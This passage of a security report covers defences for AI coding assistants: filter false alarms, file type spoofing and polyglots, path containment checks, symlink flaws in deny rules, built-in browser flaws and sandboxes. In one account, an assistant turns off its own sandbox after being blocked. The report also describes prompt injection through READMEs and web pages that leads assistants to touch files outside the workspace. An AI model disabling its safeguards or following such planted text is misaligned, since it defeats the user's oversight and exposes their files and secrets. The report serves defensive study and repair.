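If one input in 100 were hostile instead, the same filter would raise only about 0.4 false alarms for each true one. So a service under constant attack could reasonably act on a flag that a programmer's private assistant should treat with suspicion. The real share of hostile inputs probably varies widely between products, and people outside the companies that run them are unlikely to know it.

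Even a low false alarm rate can interrupt many long tasks. If an assistant reads 100 harmless tool results and the filter wrongly flags each with a probability of 0.4%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. A filter that stopped at the first flag would therefore interrupt about a third of such tasks. Real errors will cluster, since a project that contains one minified file often contains several, so some programmers would be interrupted constantly and others almost never. In Liu's measurements, ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 30.1% of tool results, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

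People also get used to false alarms. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes how noisy alerts about published secrets lead developers to spend more time sorting alerts and less time fixing real problems, and to lose confidence in the system. An assistant that keeps asking users to confirm harmless files would probably train them to click "yes".

### What to do with a flag

A low ratio shows that text is unusual for a particular tokeniser, but not what the text means or who put it there. In a coding assistant, a low ratio should therefore normally lead to closer inspection, and refusal should depend on the result.

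Ordinary code can do much of this inspection, since the harness often has a record of where a string came from. A base64 checksum in the expected field of a dependency file needs little scrutiny, while a long encoded passage in the middle of a README's prose needs more. Labelling the source of the text can also help a filter. When the source label given to one detector in Liu's study was changed from "other" to "tool result", its false positive rate on one set of harmless tool results fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

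The next step is to decode the string with the common decoders and filter the result again. *CASHEWS* does something similar for scanners that use language models to find malicious JavaScript packages. It decodes a file in repeated rounds, up to a limit, and shortens long strings and names before the model reads them. Decoding can prevent false alarms, such as when a model classified a harmless package as malicious because it contained a base64 string that held only more harmless code. Scanners could analyse between 69.1% and 85.7% of 512 large files without the preprocessing, and at least 98.8% with it. The preprocessing took a median of about 30 seconds per file, which is too slow for a coding assistant to run on everything it reads but might be acceptable for the few files that a faster filter has flagged.

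Some strings will not decode into anything readable. Most of these will be hashes, keys or compressed images, and the assistant rarely needs their contents. The harness can replace such a string with a short label in the prompt and leave the file on disk unchanged. If the task needs the original string, the assistant can continue with tighter permissions, for example without network access.

Refusal makes sense when the decoded text contains a request that the system would refuse if it were written plainly. When the hostile text is in a project file, the user probably did not write it and may still need help with the rest of the project, so the harness can withhold that passage and tell the user.

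## What happens when a file claims to be a type it is not?

An attacker can also disguise a whole file. Before a program can read a file, it must determine the file's type, and it usually relies on a label that someone else supplied.

### Three labels and how each can be false

| Label | For a JPEG picture | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Name extension | .jpg, .jpeg or .jpe | Whoever names the file |
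| Declared content type | image/jpeg | The program that sends the file |
| File signature | The bytes FF D8 at the start | Normally the program that made the file |

A file's extension is only part of its name, so renaming a script to "holiday.jpg" doesn't change its contents. The content type is a separate label that the browser sends with the file during an upload, and anyone who writes their own upload program can set it to anything. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* calls this label "trivial to spoof".

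The signature is somewhat better evidence, because it is inside the file and survives renaming. But it is easy to forge (a JPEG signature is only two bytes long), and many formats don't have one. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Where the Polyglots Are* that several common identification tools label JavaScript and PowerShell scripts simply as text. Most source code also lacks a signature, so checking signatures does little to identify the files a coding assistant reads most often.

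Attackers falsify all of these labels. MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, explains that people and programs often treat text and image files as harmless. In one example, the group Volt Typhoon gave copies of a Windows account database the extension .gif. In another, the tool HeartCrypt adds a BMP image header to disguised malware. A false label can help a file escape notice, but another program still has to run the malware.

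A file's type can affect how a coding assistant passes it to the model. According to *Multi File Read Tool (read_many_files)*, the documentation for a tool in Google's assistant Gemini CLI, the tool joins text files into a single string. It returns images, PDFs, audio and video as base64 data, but only if the request names the file or its extension.

### A false header, a polyglot and pasted text

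If someone puts a PNG signature at the front of a text file and uploads it as a picture, a program that checks only the signature will accept it. A PNG decoder also checks the data after the signature, which should be in blocks that each have a length, a type and a checksum. Ordinary text will not fit that pattern, so the decoder reports an error, and usually nothing else happens.

A mislabeled file is dangerous when one program accepts it based on one label and another handles it based on a different one. GCVE lists a case from August 2026 in Improve SEO, an add-on for WordPress websites. The add-on checked an upload's content type but saved the file in a public folder with whatever extension the visitor had chosen. Visitors without an account could therefore upload PHP programs for the server to run. GCVE's *Unrestricted Upload of File with Dangerous Type* listed 6,460 records of this general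 weakness.

A polyglot file is harder to catch because it is valid in two formats. *A dangerous matryoshka* (2026), an article from the security software vendor Kaspersky, gives the example of a PNG picture joined to a ZIP archive. Image viewers read from the beginning of the file, while archive programs use an index at the end, so the file opens in both. Other polyglots keep the second file in a comment or an unused part of the first.

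Koch and colleagues describe an older demonstration, by another researcher, of a fraud that needs no malware. A customer receives a PDF that authorises a bank transfer, signs it digitally and returns it. The file is also a valid TIFF picture of the form, with a much larger sum. The fraudster changes only the extension before sending the file to the bank, where it opens as the picture. The digital signature is still valid because the contents have not changed.

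A person might instead paste header-like text into a chat, such as %PDF or the hexadecimal digits of a PNG signature, and follow it with a request. Without an upload, the harness has no file to pass to a PDF reader or image decoder. The characters are part of the user's message and have no more technical authority than the sentence "this is a PDF", but the model may recognise them and reply as though someone had attached a document.

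Anthropic's programming interface for its Claude models receives a real image separately from the message text. The sending program puts the image data in its own field and declares the type beside it, so the service can compare the two. A support thread, *Error in TTMSMCPCloudAIService when uploading a png image to Claude API*, concerns a software component that labelled every image as JPEG. The interface refused a PNG because its contents did not match the label. This check applies only to the image field, so nothing a user types into the message can affect it.

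### The Oak Ridge study of polyglot files

Koch and most of his co-authors work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Between November 2022 and January 2023, they searched public security reports for the words "polyglot", "combined" and "contained". They counted only files valid in two published formats, leaving out pictures that merely carried encrypted instructions for other malware. They found 15 attacks that used polyglots and obtained 30 sample files.

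Sixteen of those samples were outwardly pictures, and ten of the sixteen contained PHP code. PHP skips anything that isn't PHP code, so a picture can display normally and still run as a program if a server passes it to PHP. A page with a local file inclusion flaw may pass an uploaded picture to PHP this way.

The survey shows that attackers use polyglots, but not how often. It could find only attacks that somebody had noticed, analysed and described using one of those three words. Attackers may well have used many more polyglots, since malware scanners are poor at detecting them. In an earlier evaluation, four commercial products missed all 199 malicious files that combined a JPEG with a Java program. Koch and colleagues suspect, but cannot prove, that the products identified each file as a JPEG and never examined the Java part.

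They then trained a detector called PolyConv. It reads the raw bytes in short overlapping windows and learns which patterns belong to which formats, instead of relying on a signature at the start of the file. They trained and tested it only on harmless files so that it would learn to recognise formats and not malware.

The study scores detectors with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged files that really are polyglots, with recall, the share of polyglots that the detector flags:

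F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

PolyConv scored 99.20% at separating polyglots from ordinary files and 99.47% at naming every format in a file. The best existing tools scored 93.32% and 83.74%.

These scores are less informative than they look, because the test set contained 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. A detector that flagged every file would have 100% recall, 95.5% precision and an F1 of 97.7%. If the researchers calculated PolyConv's score over the whole set, it could have wrongly flagged anywhere from none to about a third of the ordinary files. The true share is probably near the low end, since PolyConv separated the two groups almost perfectly on a measure that does not depend on a single threshold. But most uploads are ordinary files, so a company would need to know the false positive rate before using the detector.

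PolyConv may also do worse on files unlike those in the study. The researchers made their polyglots with their own program, which imitated known attacks. They did not include modern Office formats. The model can read only a limited number of bytes, so it could miss a second format deep inside a very large file.

*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2025) lists generative AI web interfaces among the systems at risk, because they rely on a file's format to decide how to handle it safely. The inference is reasonable, but the reported scores are for file identification tools, not AI products. A polyglot uploaded to a chat service would do harm through its second format only if a program there opened or ran it in that format.

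### A spoofed upload in lollms

A vulnerability published in April 2026, now listed as CVE-2026-5728, allowed falsely labelled files to be uploaded to Lollms, a chat interface to language models. Users could attach pictures to a message, but a researcher who publishes as aydinnyunus found that Lollms checked only whether the declared content type began with "image/". When the researcher labelled a small Python program as a PNG, Lollms accepted it and stored it on the server with its .py extension.

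The demonstration showed that someone with an account could store files that were not pictures and, in principle, fill the disk this way. It did not show that lollms would run the stored program, though aydinnyunus says this could happen if another part of the software, perhaps one added later, executes or converts attachments. The severity score of 6.5 out of 10 reflects this fairly limited harm and the need for an account. *PT-2026-32123 · Lollms · Lollms* (2025), a record kept by Positive Technologies, another security vendor, listed no corrected version when it was last updated in April 2026.

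The suggested fix is to open each upload with an image library and reject it if it won't open. This would stop the Python program but probably not a polyglot, because the sample code checks that the bytes form an image, then saves them unchanged under the extension the user chose. For real use, aydinnyunus therefore recommends that the server create a new image from the upload and store that instead.

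A false content type could do far more harm in n8n, a platform for automating work, often with AI services, than in lollms, where it let a file into storage. In n8n, it affected how the program processed the request. Attias (2026), of the data security company Cyera, reported in *Ni8mare* that confusion over the declared type could let an outsider without an account take full control of a server. According to SecurityWeek, n8n confirmed in a notice that an outsider could read files on the server, though only through certain workflows that used forms. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity, and n8n fixed it in version 1.121.0.

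### Damaged documents in Cursor

Sometimes the software itself gets a file's type wrong. In July 2026, Kupchik reported in *For an IDE, Cursor Doesn't Really Know its Files* that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, was sending Office documents to its model as damaged text. Kupchik works for Lumia, which sells tools for monitoring companies' use of AI.

Cursor damaged the documents by reading them as UTF-8 text. A Word document is a compressed archive, and many of its bytes are not valid UTF-8. Cursor replaced these different bytes with the same standard placeholder character, so nobody could reconstruct the original document. The document's signature, its first four bytes, is valid UTF-8, so it would survive even though most of the contents were lost.

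Cursor's assistant then usually wrote a script to extract the text from the original file. Kupchik says this doubled or tripled token use. Cursor's staff confirmed the cause in the forum thread *Cursor Can't Handle Attached DOCX Files*, calling it "a bug on our side". They were still tracking the faults in that thread after a user reported trouble with a build from September 2026.

Kupchik showed that the fault wasted work and damaged data. He also argues that it makes Cursor harder to supervise, because a company's monitoring software cannot inspect a document it cannot reconstruct. That is plausible, and it matters to companies that want to know whether employees are sending out confidential files. But Lumia sells such monitoring, and the report does not describe any leak that went unnoticed because of the fault. Monitoring software might also still be able to inspect the text that the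 assistant's script extracts, since that text has to reach the model.

Other products have had similar faults. In *AI Studio mangles binary files on GitHub commits*, users of Google's AI Studio complained that it damaged images when saving projects to GitHub, and one later confirmed that Google had fixed this. Baris, a Cursor user, sent a Cursor cloud agent an SVG, which is a picture stored as text, in a field meant for formats such as PNG and JPEG. The agent got stuck, according to the staff reply in *Cursor Cloud Agent API Prompt with Image is NOT Working*. These were reliability problems, and none of the reports showed an outsider gaining access to anything.

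### Accept few types and check the contents

The simplest defence is to accept only the file types a feature needs. OWASP suggests a single agreed format for a picture upload, and advises against listing the dangerous types instead. The list of accepted types has to apply to every method of adding a file. In *Unable to attach spreadsheets when clicking the paperclip icon from Cursor agents*, Sid_Garimella asked why Cursor refused a spreadsheet through its attachment button but accepted it by dragging. Cursor's staff explained that only the button had a list of permitted formats. This would have been a security flaw in a product that relied on the list for safety, but it wasn't one in Cursor, because dragging only inserted a reference to a file that the assistant could open anyway.

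Listing supported file types in documentation doesn't enforce them either. In *Undocumented Behavior*, a user of Google's developer forum reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, answered questions about a Word document and a compiled program, though neither file type was on its list. The report is unconfirmed. A coding assistant can restrict attachments to listed types, but it can't do the same for a whole repository, which may contain almost any kind of file.

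The server should also identify each file from its contents and compare the result with the extension and content type. MITRE ATT&CK recommends blocking the execution of files whose header and extension do not match. This check catches carelessly disguised files and some honest mistakes, such as the mislabelled PNG. It does not catch a polyglot whose extension matches its first format, and it is of little use for formats that have no signature. OWASP warns against relying on signatures alone, and Koch and colleagues recommend a detector that looks for several formats in one file.

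### Open the file in isolation, then rebuild it

A thorough check has to open the file, and a malformed file may exploit a flaw in the decoder that reads it. GCVE describes a 2024 flaw in Synapse, a chat server, that let users make it generate thumbnails of unusual image formats. To read these formats, the server could call outside programs that its developers had not meant to expose to untrusted files. Synapse needed a shorter list of formats, but any decoder that handles untrusted files, including a script that a coding assistant writes to open a Word document, should also run in a sandbox without access to the network or other users' data. The sandbox limits the damage if the decoder fails, but the model still receives whatever text or image the decoder produces.

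Rebuilding a file removes much of what a polyglot depends on. Koch and colleagues wrote a tool called ImSan that opens a picture, keeps only what is needed to display it, and writes that to a new file without the metadata. This removes anything in a comment, in unused space or after the end of the picture. They tried ImSan on 392 randomly chosen image polyglots, inspected the results by hand, and found that it had disarmed all of them.

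ImSan had no failures in 392 attempts, so its true failure rate on similar files is probably below 1%. But all the files came from the researchers' own generator, and none was designed to defeat ImSan. ImSan also depends on an image library that had two reported vulnerabilities in 2022, so the researchers advise running it in isolation too.

This method suits pictures because their purpose is fairly simple. PDFs and Office documents have many more features, and a rebuilt copy may lose some that the user needs. Source code is even less suitable. A tool could remove the comments, but programmers rely on them, and it has no general way to identify which of the remaining instructions the project needs. For formats that are hard to rebuild, Koch and colleagues suggest using a detector instead.

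### Never run an upload, and distrust valid documents

A server should store uploads where it will never execute them, under names it generates itself. This protects against mistakes in all the earlier checks, since PHP code in a picture is harmless if nothing passes the picture to PHP. In 2008, when people were hiding Java programs in GIFs, Willison's *Evil GIFs* even suggested that websites stop validating uploads and serve them from a separate domain instead. Scripts in an upload would then run without the main site's privileges.

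A coding assistant can follow this rule for attached pictures and documents, but not for the whole workspace, because running the project's code is often part of its job. It can run that code in a sandbox and ask before running anything new. The path check should handle files that redirect to other files.

None of these measures removes an instruction from a valid document. A README can have the right extension, contain only ordinary text and still include a sentence meant to mislead the model. Similarly, a sentence visible in a screenshot remains after ImSan rebuilds the file, and a model that can read pictures will read it. OWASP writes that rewriting an image "destroys any kind of malicious content injected" in it, which may be true of hidden code but is not true of visible text. Rebuilding helps a little, because it removes metadata and comments where an outsider could hide text from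 the user.

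## How do path checks in coding assistants fail, and how are they repaired?

If a sentence in a README causes a coding assistant to try to open a file outside the workspace, the harness receives an ordinary tool call that doesn't show whether the path came from the user's request or from a stranger's text. The harness therefore has to treat every path the model supplies as untrusted input, just as a web programmer should treat anything a visitor sends.

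The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft* (2025) describes flaws that the researcher Ari Marzouk found over six months in code editors with AI features, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. In a typical attack, a prompt injection misled the model, the harness carried out the resulting tool calls without asking the user, and an ordinary editor feature then caused the harm. In some cases the assistant read a sensitive file and then wrote a project file that made the editor send the sensitive data to an outside server. According to Marzouk, developers considered these features safe because they had been in the editors for years. That assumption was reasonable when only the user could trigger them.

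A more cautious model might make an attack on such a flaw less likely, but it would not repair the flaw. zenniskayy (2026), in *[Eclipse Theia] Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write*, tried three models on a flaw in Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors. One model wrote a path that led out of the workspace, another kept its change inside, and the third failed to make a working tool call. Theia had the same flaw each time, so the next model, or a differently worded README, could still make the attack work again.

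### Tools with no containment check

A containment check tests whether a path leads into the workspace before a tool uses it. According to zenniskayy's report of 24 July 2026, five of the file-changing tools in Theia's assistant had no such check.

Theia added the path the model gave it to the end of the workspace path, just as the faulty profile page did with a visitor's path. If the workspace was /work/app and the model asked to write to ../notes.txt, where the two dots mean "the folder above", the text ended up in /work/notes.txt, outside the workspace. In Theia's Agent Mode, this normally happened without a confirmation prompt.

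Writing outside a workspace can be serious because some files there contain commands that the computer runs later, for example when someone opens a terminal. zenniskayy showed that an attacker could use such a file to run code with all the permissions of Theia's server program. If several people share that server, their files are at risk too.

Other assistants have had similar flaws. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-8770* describes one in Continue, an open-source assistant, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62356* (2025) describes one in Qodo Gen. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, reported one in Windsurf in *Path Traversal in File Tools Allowing Arbitrary Filesystem Access* (2025). The severity scores in the table use CVSS, a common scale from 0 to 10.

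| Assistant | Affected part | What the flaw allowed | Severity | Fix listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse Theia 1.73 | Five file-changing tools | Writing and deleting files outside the workspace | 8.8 (reporter's own score) | None |
| Continue, up to 1.2.22 | Tool that lists a folder's contents | Looking into folders outside the intended one | 4.8 | None; the developers did not reply |
| Qodo Gen, all versions | File reading | Reading files outside the project | 7.5 | None |
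| Windsurf, up to 1.12.12 | File-reading and file-writing tools | Reading and overwriting files outside the project | 9.8 | None |

A product may have been fixed even if these records list no fix, because the people who keep them do not always add later repairs. Users can check the developers' own release notes.

zenniskayy's score of 8.8 and HiddenLayer's 9.8 differ because of a single category. zenniskayy counted the attack as needing some action by the user, who has to ask the assistant to work on the hostile project, and HiddenLayer did not. Since HiddenLayer's demonstration also depended on an assistant processing a README, 8.8 seems fairer for both. Continue's score is much lower mainly because the attacker must already have access to the user's computer.

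In the Windsurf demonstration, the README falsely gave the root of the disk as the workspace's location. The assistant then read and overwrote a file in an unrelated folder. HiddenLayer's account doesn't establish why this worked. The harness may have taken the workspace's location from the model's prompt, or it may have had no path check, in which case the false statement only had to mislead the model.

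In either case, a harness can tell the model where the workspace is, as Codex does, but its path check must use a separate record that no text in the prompt can change. Windsurf also ran its writing tool even though the tester had put that tool on a deny list and turned off automatic execution. This is arguably the worse failure, because a user who has forbidden a tool has good reason to think it cannot run.

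### Tools that skip an existing check

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers. One of its tools edits files by applying a patch, which is a list of changes. *AI SAST Finding* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a flaw in how this tool handled paths. Kennedy works for Endor Labs, whose code-scanning product found the flaw.

The tool's code checked paths only if someone had configured a sandbox folder, and it raised an error when a path led out of that folder. Otherwise, OpenClaw passed the path to the operating system without a check. This was the default for anyone who ran OpenClaw directly on their computer instead of in a container, an isolated environment for running a program.

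The flaw, which had a severity score of 8.8, let an attacker with a valid access token for OpenClaw's API write or delete files outside the workspace. The model often, but not always, refused to produce a path outside the workspace. When it did produce one, only installations with a sandbox folder blocked it.

Kennedy reported the flaw on 5 February 2026, and the maintainers released a fix nine days later in version 2026.2.14. OpenClaw now keeps the patch tool inside the workspace by default, and users must turn off the restriction to let it write elsewhere. This default is better because the check now stays on if users forget about the setting.

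Five of Theia's tools skipped its path check because they still called an unsafe function for resolving paths, although the developers had written a safer one in the same source file. zenniskayy calls this an incomplete fix and recommends that every file-changing tool use the safer function, and that Theia check the path again in the code that finally writes or deletes the file.

The second repair will probably last longer. A programmer who adds a sixth tool may not know about the safer function, but if the tool has to write files through the same code as the others, its paths are checked anyway.

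### Checking the link instead of its target

A path check that runs every time can still fail if it checks the wrong path. Suppose a project contains a symbolic link called manual.txt that points to /work/private/plan.txt. A check based only on the name accepts the file because it appears to be in the workspace. The operating system then follows the link and opens the private plan. An outsider can set this up because Git can store symbolic links in a repository and recreate them on the computer of anyone who copies it.

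Anthropic has fixed this fault twice in its coding assistant, Claude Code. Both flaws affected deny rules, which users write to list files the assistant must not open. The maintainer's advisory of 3 October 2025, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), states that Claude Code "failed to account for symlinks" when it checked these rules. The assistant could therefore open a denied file through a link if it had access to that link.

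Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 1.0.120, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59829*. SentinelOne, a security vendor, adds in its own *CVE-2025-59829* that the new version follows symbolic links before it compares a path with the rules.

Four months later, Anthropic published another advisory about deny rules and symbolic links, which appears in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026). The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected, including those released after the first repair. The advisory does not explain why the problem remained. The first repair may have missed one way of reaching a file, or a later change may have undone it. An automatic test that tries to read a denied file through a link would guard against such a change if developers ran it on every file-reading tool before each release.

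The security company Terra Security found the second flaw and describes it in *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface*. The company's researcher denied Claude Code access to a file, created a link to it that was named like a Python program, and found that the assistant read the file through the link. The article adds that comments in a hostile repository could encourage an assistant to inspect such a link.

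The flaw was in the ordinary code that Claude Code used to handle links, so Anthropic could repair it by changing that code, without making the model better at recognising misleading comments. Terra presents this as an attack on meaning instead of code, but that describes only how an outsider might lead the model to the link.

The published severity scores for these two flaws differ widely. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) rates the first at 2.3 (low), while CERT.hr rates it 6.5 on an older version of the scale. For the second, CVELogic's *CVE-2026-25724* lists the "low" rating from GitHub's advisory alongside two sub-scores that add up to 7.5.

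Much of the disagreement over the first flaw is about how serious it is to expose one denied file. A user who denied access to a file presumably thought it was sensitive, which supports the higher score. But the attack needs a link in the right place and an assistant that reads it, and an outsider would still have to get the contents off the user's computer. A company should probably ignore the score and check which files its own deny rules protect.

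The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that the same fault can affect the prompts six assistants use to ask a user to approve an edit.

### Flaws in built-in browsers

Some coding assistants now include a browser so that the user and the model can preview a web page they are building. An ordinary browser stops a page stored on the computer from reading other files there. But a preview often needs the page's own pictures and scripts, so developers loosened this restriction, in some cases too far.

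Forever Security reported flaws in five built-in browsers on 29 October 2026 and named the pattern EMBRACE. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, notes that the company sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is partly advertising, but finds the technical details well documented.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a gap in the path checks of the code editor VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Both let a local page read only files in its project folder, but they did not apply this limit to web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start. A worker could therefore read any file on the computer that the user's account could read. Codex did not limit local pages to a folder.

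| Product | Flaw | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | No folder check for local pages | Not fixed; OpenAI had not answered a report from July |
| VS Code | Web workers skipped the folder check | Not fixed; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | Web workers skipped the folder check | Fixed, though Anthropic declined Forever's report |
| Cursor | A page could pass a hidden command to the assistant | Fixed on 1 October |
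| GitHub Copilot | A page could display a false web address | Fixed on 13 October |

An attacker could use the file-reading flaws only if someone opened a hostile project and clicked a link to a page in it. On Forever's own test computer, this was enough to collect login keys and access tokens and send them out. The two products without a fix were therefore still a risk to developers who work with strangers' projects.

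Anthropic did accept a report that Noma Security filed one day after Forever's, probably about the same weakness or a closely related one. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes Noma's finding, which Anthropic rated 8.7. The preview pane in Claude Code's desktop version had three protections: a rule that blocked scripts, isolation of the page from other content, and a filter on the files it could request. But the program used different code to display large web pages, and the rule against scripts did not apply to them. Noma also found a way around the file filter.

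Anthropic first blocked direct file reads. The researchers then read files through a web worker, and Anthropic closed that route in version 1.30096.1. As in Theia, the developers had protected one route to the files and missed another. They can avoid this by putting the check in the code that reads from the disk for the browser, where it will cover every file request, including those from pages and workers.

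### The containment algorithm

A harness can avoid all three faults by sending every file request through one function. zenniskayy's recommendations for Theia cover several of these steps:

1. Read the workspace's location from the harness's own settings and convert it to canonical form. This is the permitted root.
2. Interpret the requested path as starting from that root, unless it is already a full path. Then resolve it completely, following every symbolic link.
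3. If the file does not exist yet, resolve the nearest folder above it that does exist and add the remaining names. Refuse the request if any of those names means "the folder above".
4. Split the resolved path and the root into folder names. Continue only if the path begins with all the root's folder names, in the same order.
5. Compare the resolved path, not the requested one, with the user's deny rules.
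6. Open the same object that passed the check.
7. Refuse the request if any step fails or gives an unclear result.

The second step has to follow links in the same order as the operating system. Suppose /work/app contains a link named docs that points to /shared/manuals, and the model requests docs/../plan.txt. A program that only tidies the text will cancel docs against the two dots and get /work/app/plan.txt. Linux and macOS follow the link to /shared/manuals first, then go up one level and get /shared/plan.txt. The harness should use the system's own function for resolving paths, so that both get the same path.

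The fourth step compares folder names because a comparison of plain text can mistake one folder for another. In this example, the permitted root is /work/app:

| Resolved path | Does its text begin with /work/app? | Folder and file names | Inside the root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| /work/app/src/main.py | Yes | work, app, src, main.py | Yes |
| /work/app-old/notes.txt | Yes | work, app-old, notes.txt | No |
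| /work/notes.txt | No | work, notes.txt | No |

The path /work/app-old starts with /work/app, so a text comparison accepts it even though it is a different folder. If the harness splits the paths into folder names first, it compares "app" with "app-old" and refuses access. Adding a slash to the end of the root also fixes this case, but the slash is easy to forget, and the root itself then needs a separate check.

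Path checks can also fail over capitalization. Windows and macOS usually treat "App" and "app" as the same folder, while most Linux systems do not. A check that ignores this difference might refuse a legitimate file or, more seriously, fail to match a deny rule.

A permitted root directory is generally easier to enforce than a list of forbidden files. The list has to include every sensitive file on the computer and will probably miss some. With a permitted root, the harness refuses access to anything outside that directory. Deny rules are still useful for sensitive files inside the workspace, such as a settings file containing passwords.

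Users sometimes need files from outside the workspace, such as a library in another folder. A harness can let them add that folder as a second permitted root instead of turning off the check. Theia already has a setting for permitted outside paths, but the five vulnerable tools did not use it.

zenniskayy also suggests tests for the repair. Theia should refuse paths that go up one level or several, percent-encoded versions of them, and versions with the backslashes that Windows uses. It should still accept a path that enters a subfolder and comes back up without leaving the workspace. The last test matters because a programmer could pass all the others by refusing every path with two dots in it, and would then break some legitimate requests. The developers should run the tests on workspaces with one root and with several, since Theia handles these in different parts of its code.

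### When a file changes after the check

A path can be safe when the harness checks it but unsafe by the time the harness opens it, a problem programmers call a race between check and use. Suppose the harness resolves /work/app/notes.txt and finds an ordinary file inside the workspace. Before the harness opens it, another program replaces the file with a symbolic link of the same name. The harness then opens the approved name and reaches the link's target.

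An outside attacker usually needs a program already running on the computer to win this race. In a coding assistant, that could be a still-running test script from the hostile project that the assistant started earlier. The risk is greatest when the shell tool runs in a sandbox but the file-reading tool does not. The script cannot open a private file itself, but it can swap in a link to one at the right moment so that the file-reading tool opens it. If the harness then writes the contents somewhere in the workspace, the script can read them.

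An approval prompt can make the race much easier to win. The gap between checking a file and opening it normally lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but a user may take half a minute to approve an edit. A harness that checks the path before showing the prompt should check it again after the user approves.

Even a second check leaves a short gap if the harness then opens the file by name. The full repair uses a file handle, which the operating system gives a program when it opens a file. The handle keeps referring to that file even if someone changes what the name points to. The harness can open the file, get its location from the system, compare that location with the root, and then read through the same handle. For a write, it has to open the file without emptying it, or a refused request could still destroy the contents.

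Creating and deleting files needs a slightly different method. The harness can open the parent folder, check it, and then create or delete the file by name in that open folder. Linux also lets a program open a path only if it never leaves a given folder, either by moving up to a parent folder or by following a link, so the check and the opening happen in one operation.

Attackers could exploit the flaws in Theia, OpenClaw and Claude Code's deny rules without a race condition, because each harness either skipped the check or checked the wrong path. Developers with limited time should fix those mistakes first, but a tool that works with untrusted projects should eventually prevent race conditions too.

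### What an operating-system sandbox adds

A path check in the harness covers only the paths passed to the harness. If the model requests a run of a project's tests, the harness can check the command that starts them. But the test program may then open hundreds of files that aren't named in the command, and even a carefully written containment function won't catch these.

An operating-system sandbox can catch file accesses that a path check misses, because it restricts any programs that a command starts and acts only when one of them tries to open a file. It also largely removes the race between check and use, because the operating system itself follows any links, checks the file and opens it.

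The sandbox protects only against programs that run inside it. External tools connected to Codex run outside it, and Theia's file-changing tools wrote through a server program with all of that program's rights. In zenniskayy's test, the server ran as the administrator, so the demonstration could change practically anything in the container. zenniskayy recommends running the server under an ordinary, non-administrator account and preventing the assistant from writing to the user's home folder. Running the built-in file tools in the sandbox too would limit the harm from a faulty path check.

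Sandboxes can also have flaws, such as one that Rapid7, a security vendor, lists in Claude Code from version 2.1.38 until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. It involved how Claude Code handled worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git project. A hostile repository could use symbolic links and a Git feature to overwrite files in the user's home folder, and some of those files contain commands that run later, outside the macOS sandbox. The attack worked reliably only if the user copied the repository and ran Claude Code on it, but that is a normal way to use a coding assistant.

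Even a sound sandbox has to let the assistant write to the workspace, where some files contain commands that other programs run. Git, for example, can run scripts from a project's Git folder whenever the user commits a change. If the assistant alters one of these scripts and the user later runs Git outside the sandbox, the script runs with the user's full permissions. The sandbox should make these files read-only, and the harness should ask the user before changing them.

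The model should not be able to turn off the sandbox. In Forever Security's test of Cursor, a web page contained a hidden command, which the assistant read and asked to run. The user approved it with one keypress, and the sandbox blocked it. The assistant then turned off the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. According to Help Net Security, the attack did not work every time because it depended on the model's behaviour. A harness can keep the sandbox setting out of the model's tools, so that only the user can change it.

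## Does trusting a folder or approving an edit settle who is responsible?

Coding assistants leave some security decisions to the user. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before starting work in it, and many assistants ask again before changing a file. If an attack succeeds after the user has said yes, the assistant's maker can argue that the user accepted the risk. In July 2026, two security companies published attacks that tested this argument. Both used symbolic links in a repository, and the makers of the affected assistants disagreed about whether the attacks exposed flaws.

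### An outside file in the first request

Many projects contain a file of standing instructions for coding assistants. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md, and according to Anthropic's documentation, it can import other files. When a session starts, Claude Code adds the text of the imported files to the prompt along with the instructions.

Tego AI (2026), which sells software for controlling AI agents, announced on 24 July that an import could use a symbolic link to reach a file outside the project. A developer copies a repository containing such a link, starts Claude Code and confirms that the folder is trusted. Claude Code then follows the link and includes the file in its first request to the model. The attack works on any file the developer's account can read.

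This is the closest counterpart to local file inclusion in a coding assistant. The path comes from whoever wrote the repository, rather than from a visitor's request as in MITRE's PHP example, and the harness loads the file during normal start-up. The model has not run yet, so even a more cautious one could not refuse, and there is no tool call for the harness to check.

The first time Claude Code finds an import from outside the working folder, it is supposed to list the files and ask for approval. Anthropic had already documented this dialog in June. According to Tego, the dialog did not appear because Claude Code checked the name of the link, which was inside the project, rather than the file it led to. Claude Code's deny rules had the same fault twice, and it was fixed each time. Tego considers both fixes correct, but they were in the permission system, and a different part of the program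 loads instruction files.

The import alone sends the file to the company that runs the model, and the attacker still needs a way to get it from there. Tego's headline, which says that the link "silently sends files to attackers", therefore overstates the finding. Tego adds that a settings file in the repository can redirect Claude Code's requests to a server the repository's author chooses, and says this was already known. The headline is accurate when the two tricks are combined. Even without the redirect, a private file leaves the computer without the developer's knowledge, which could break a company's rules on confidential data.

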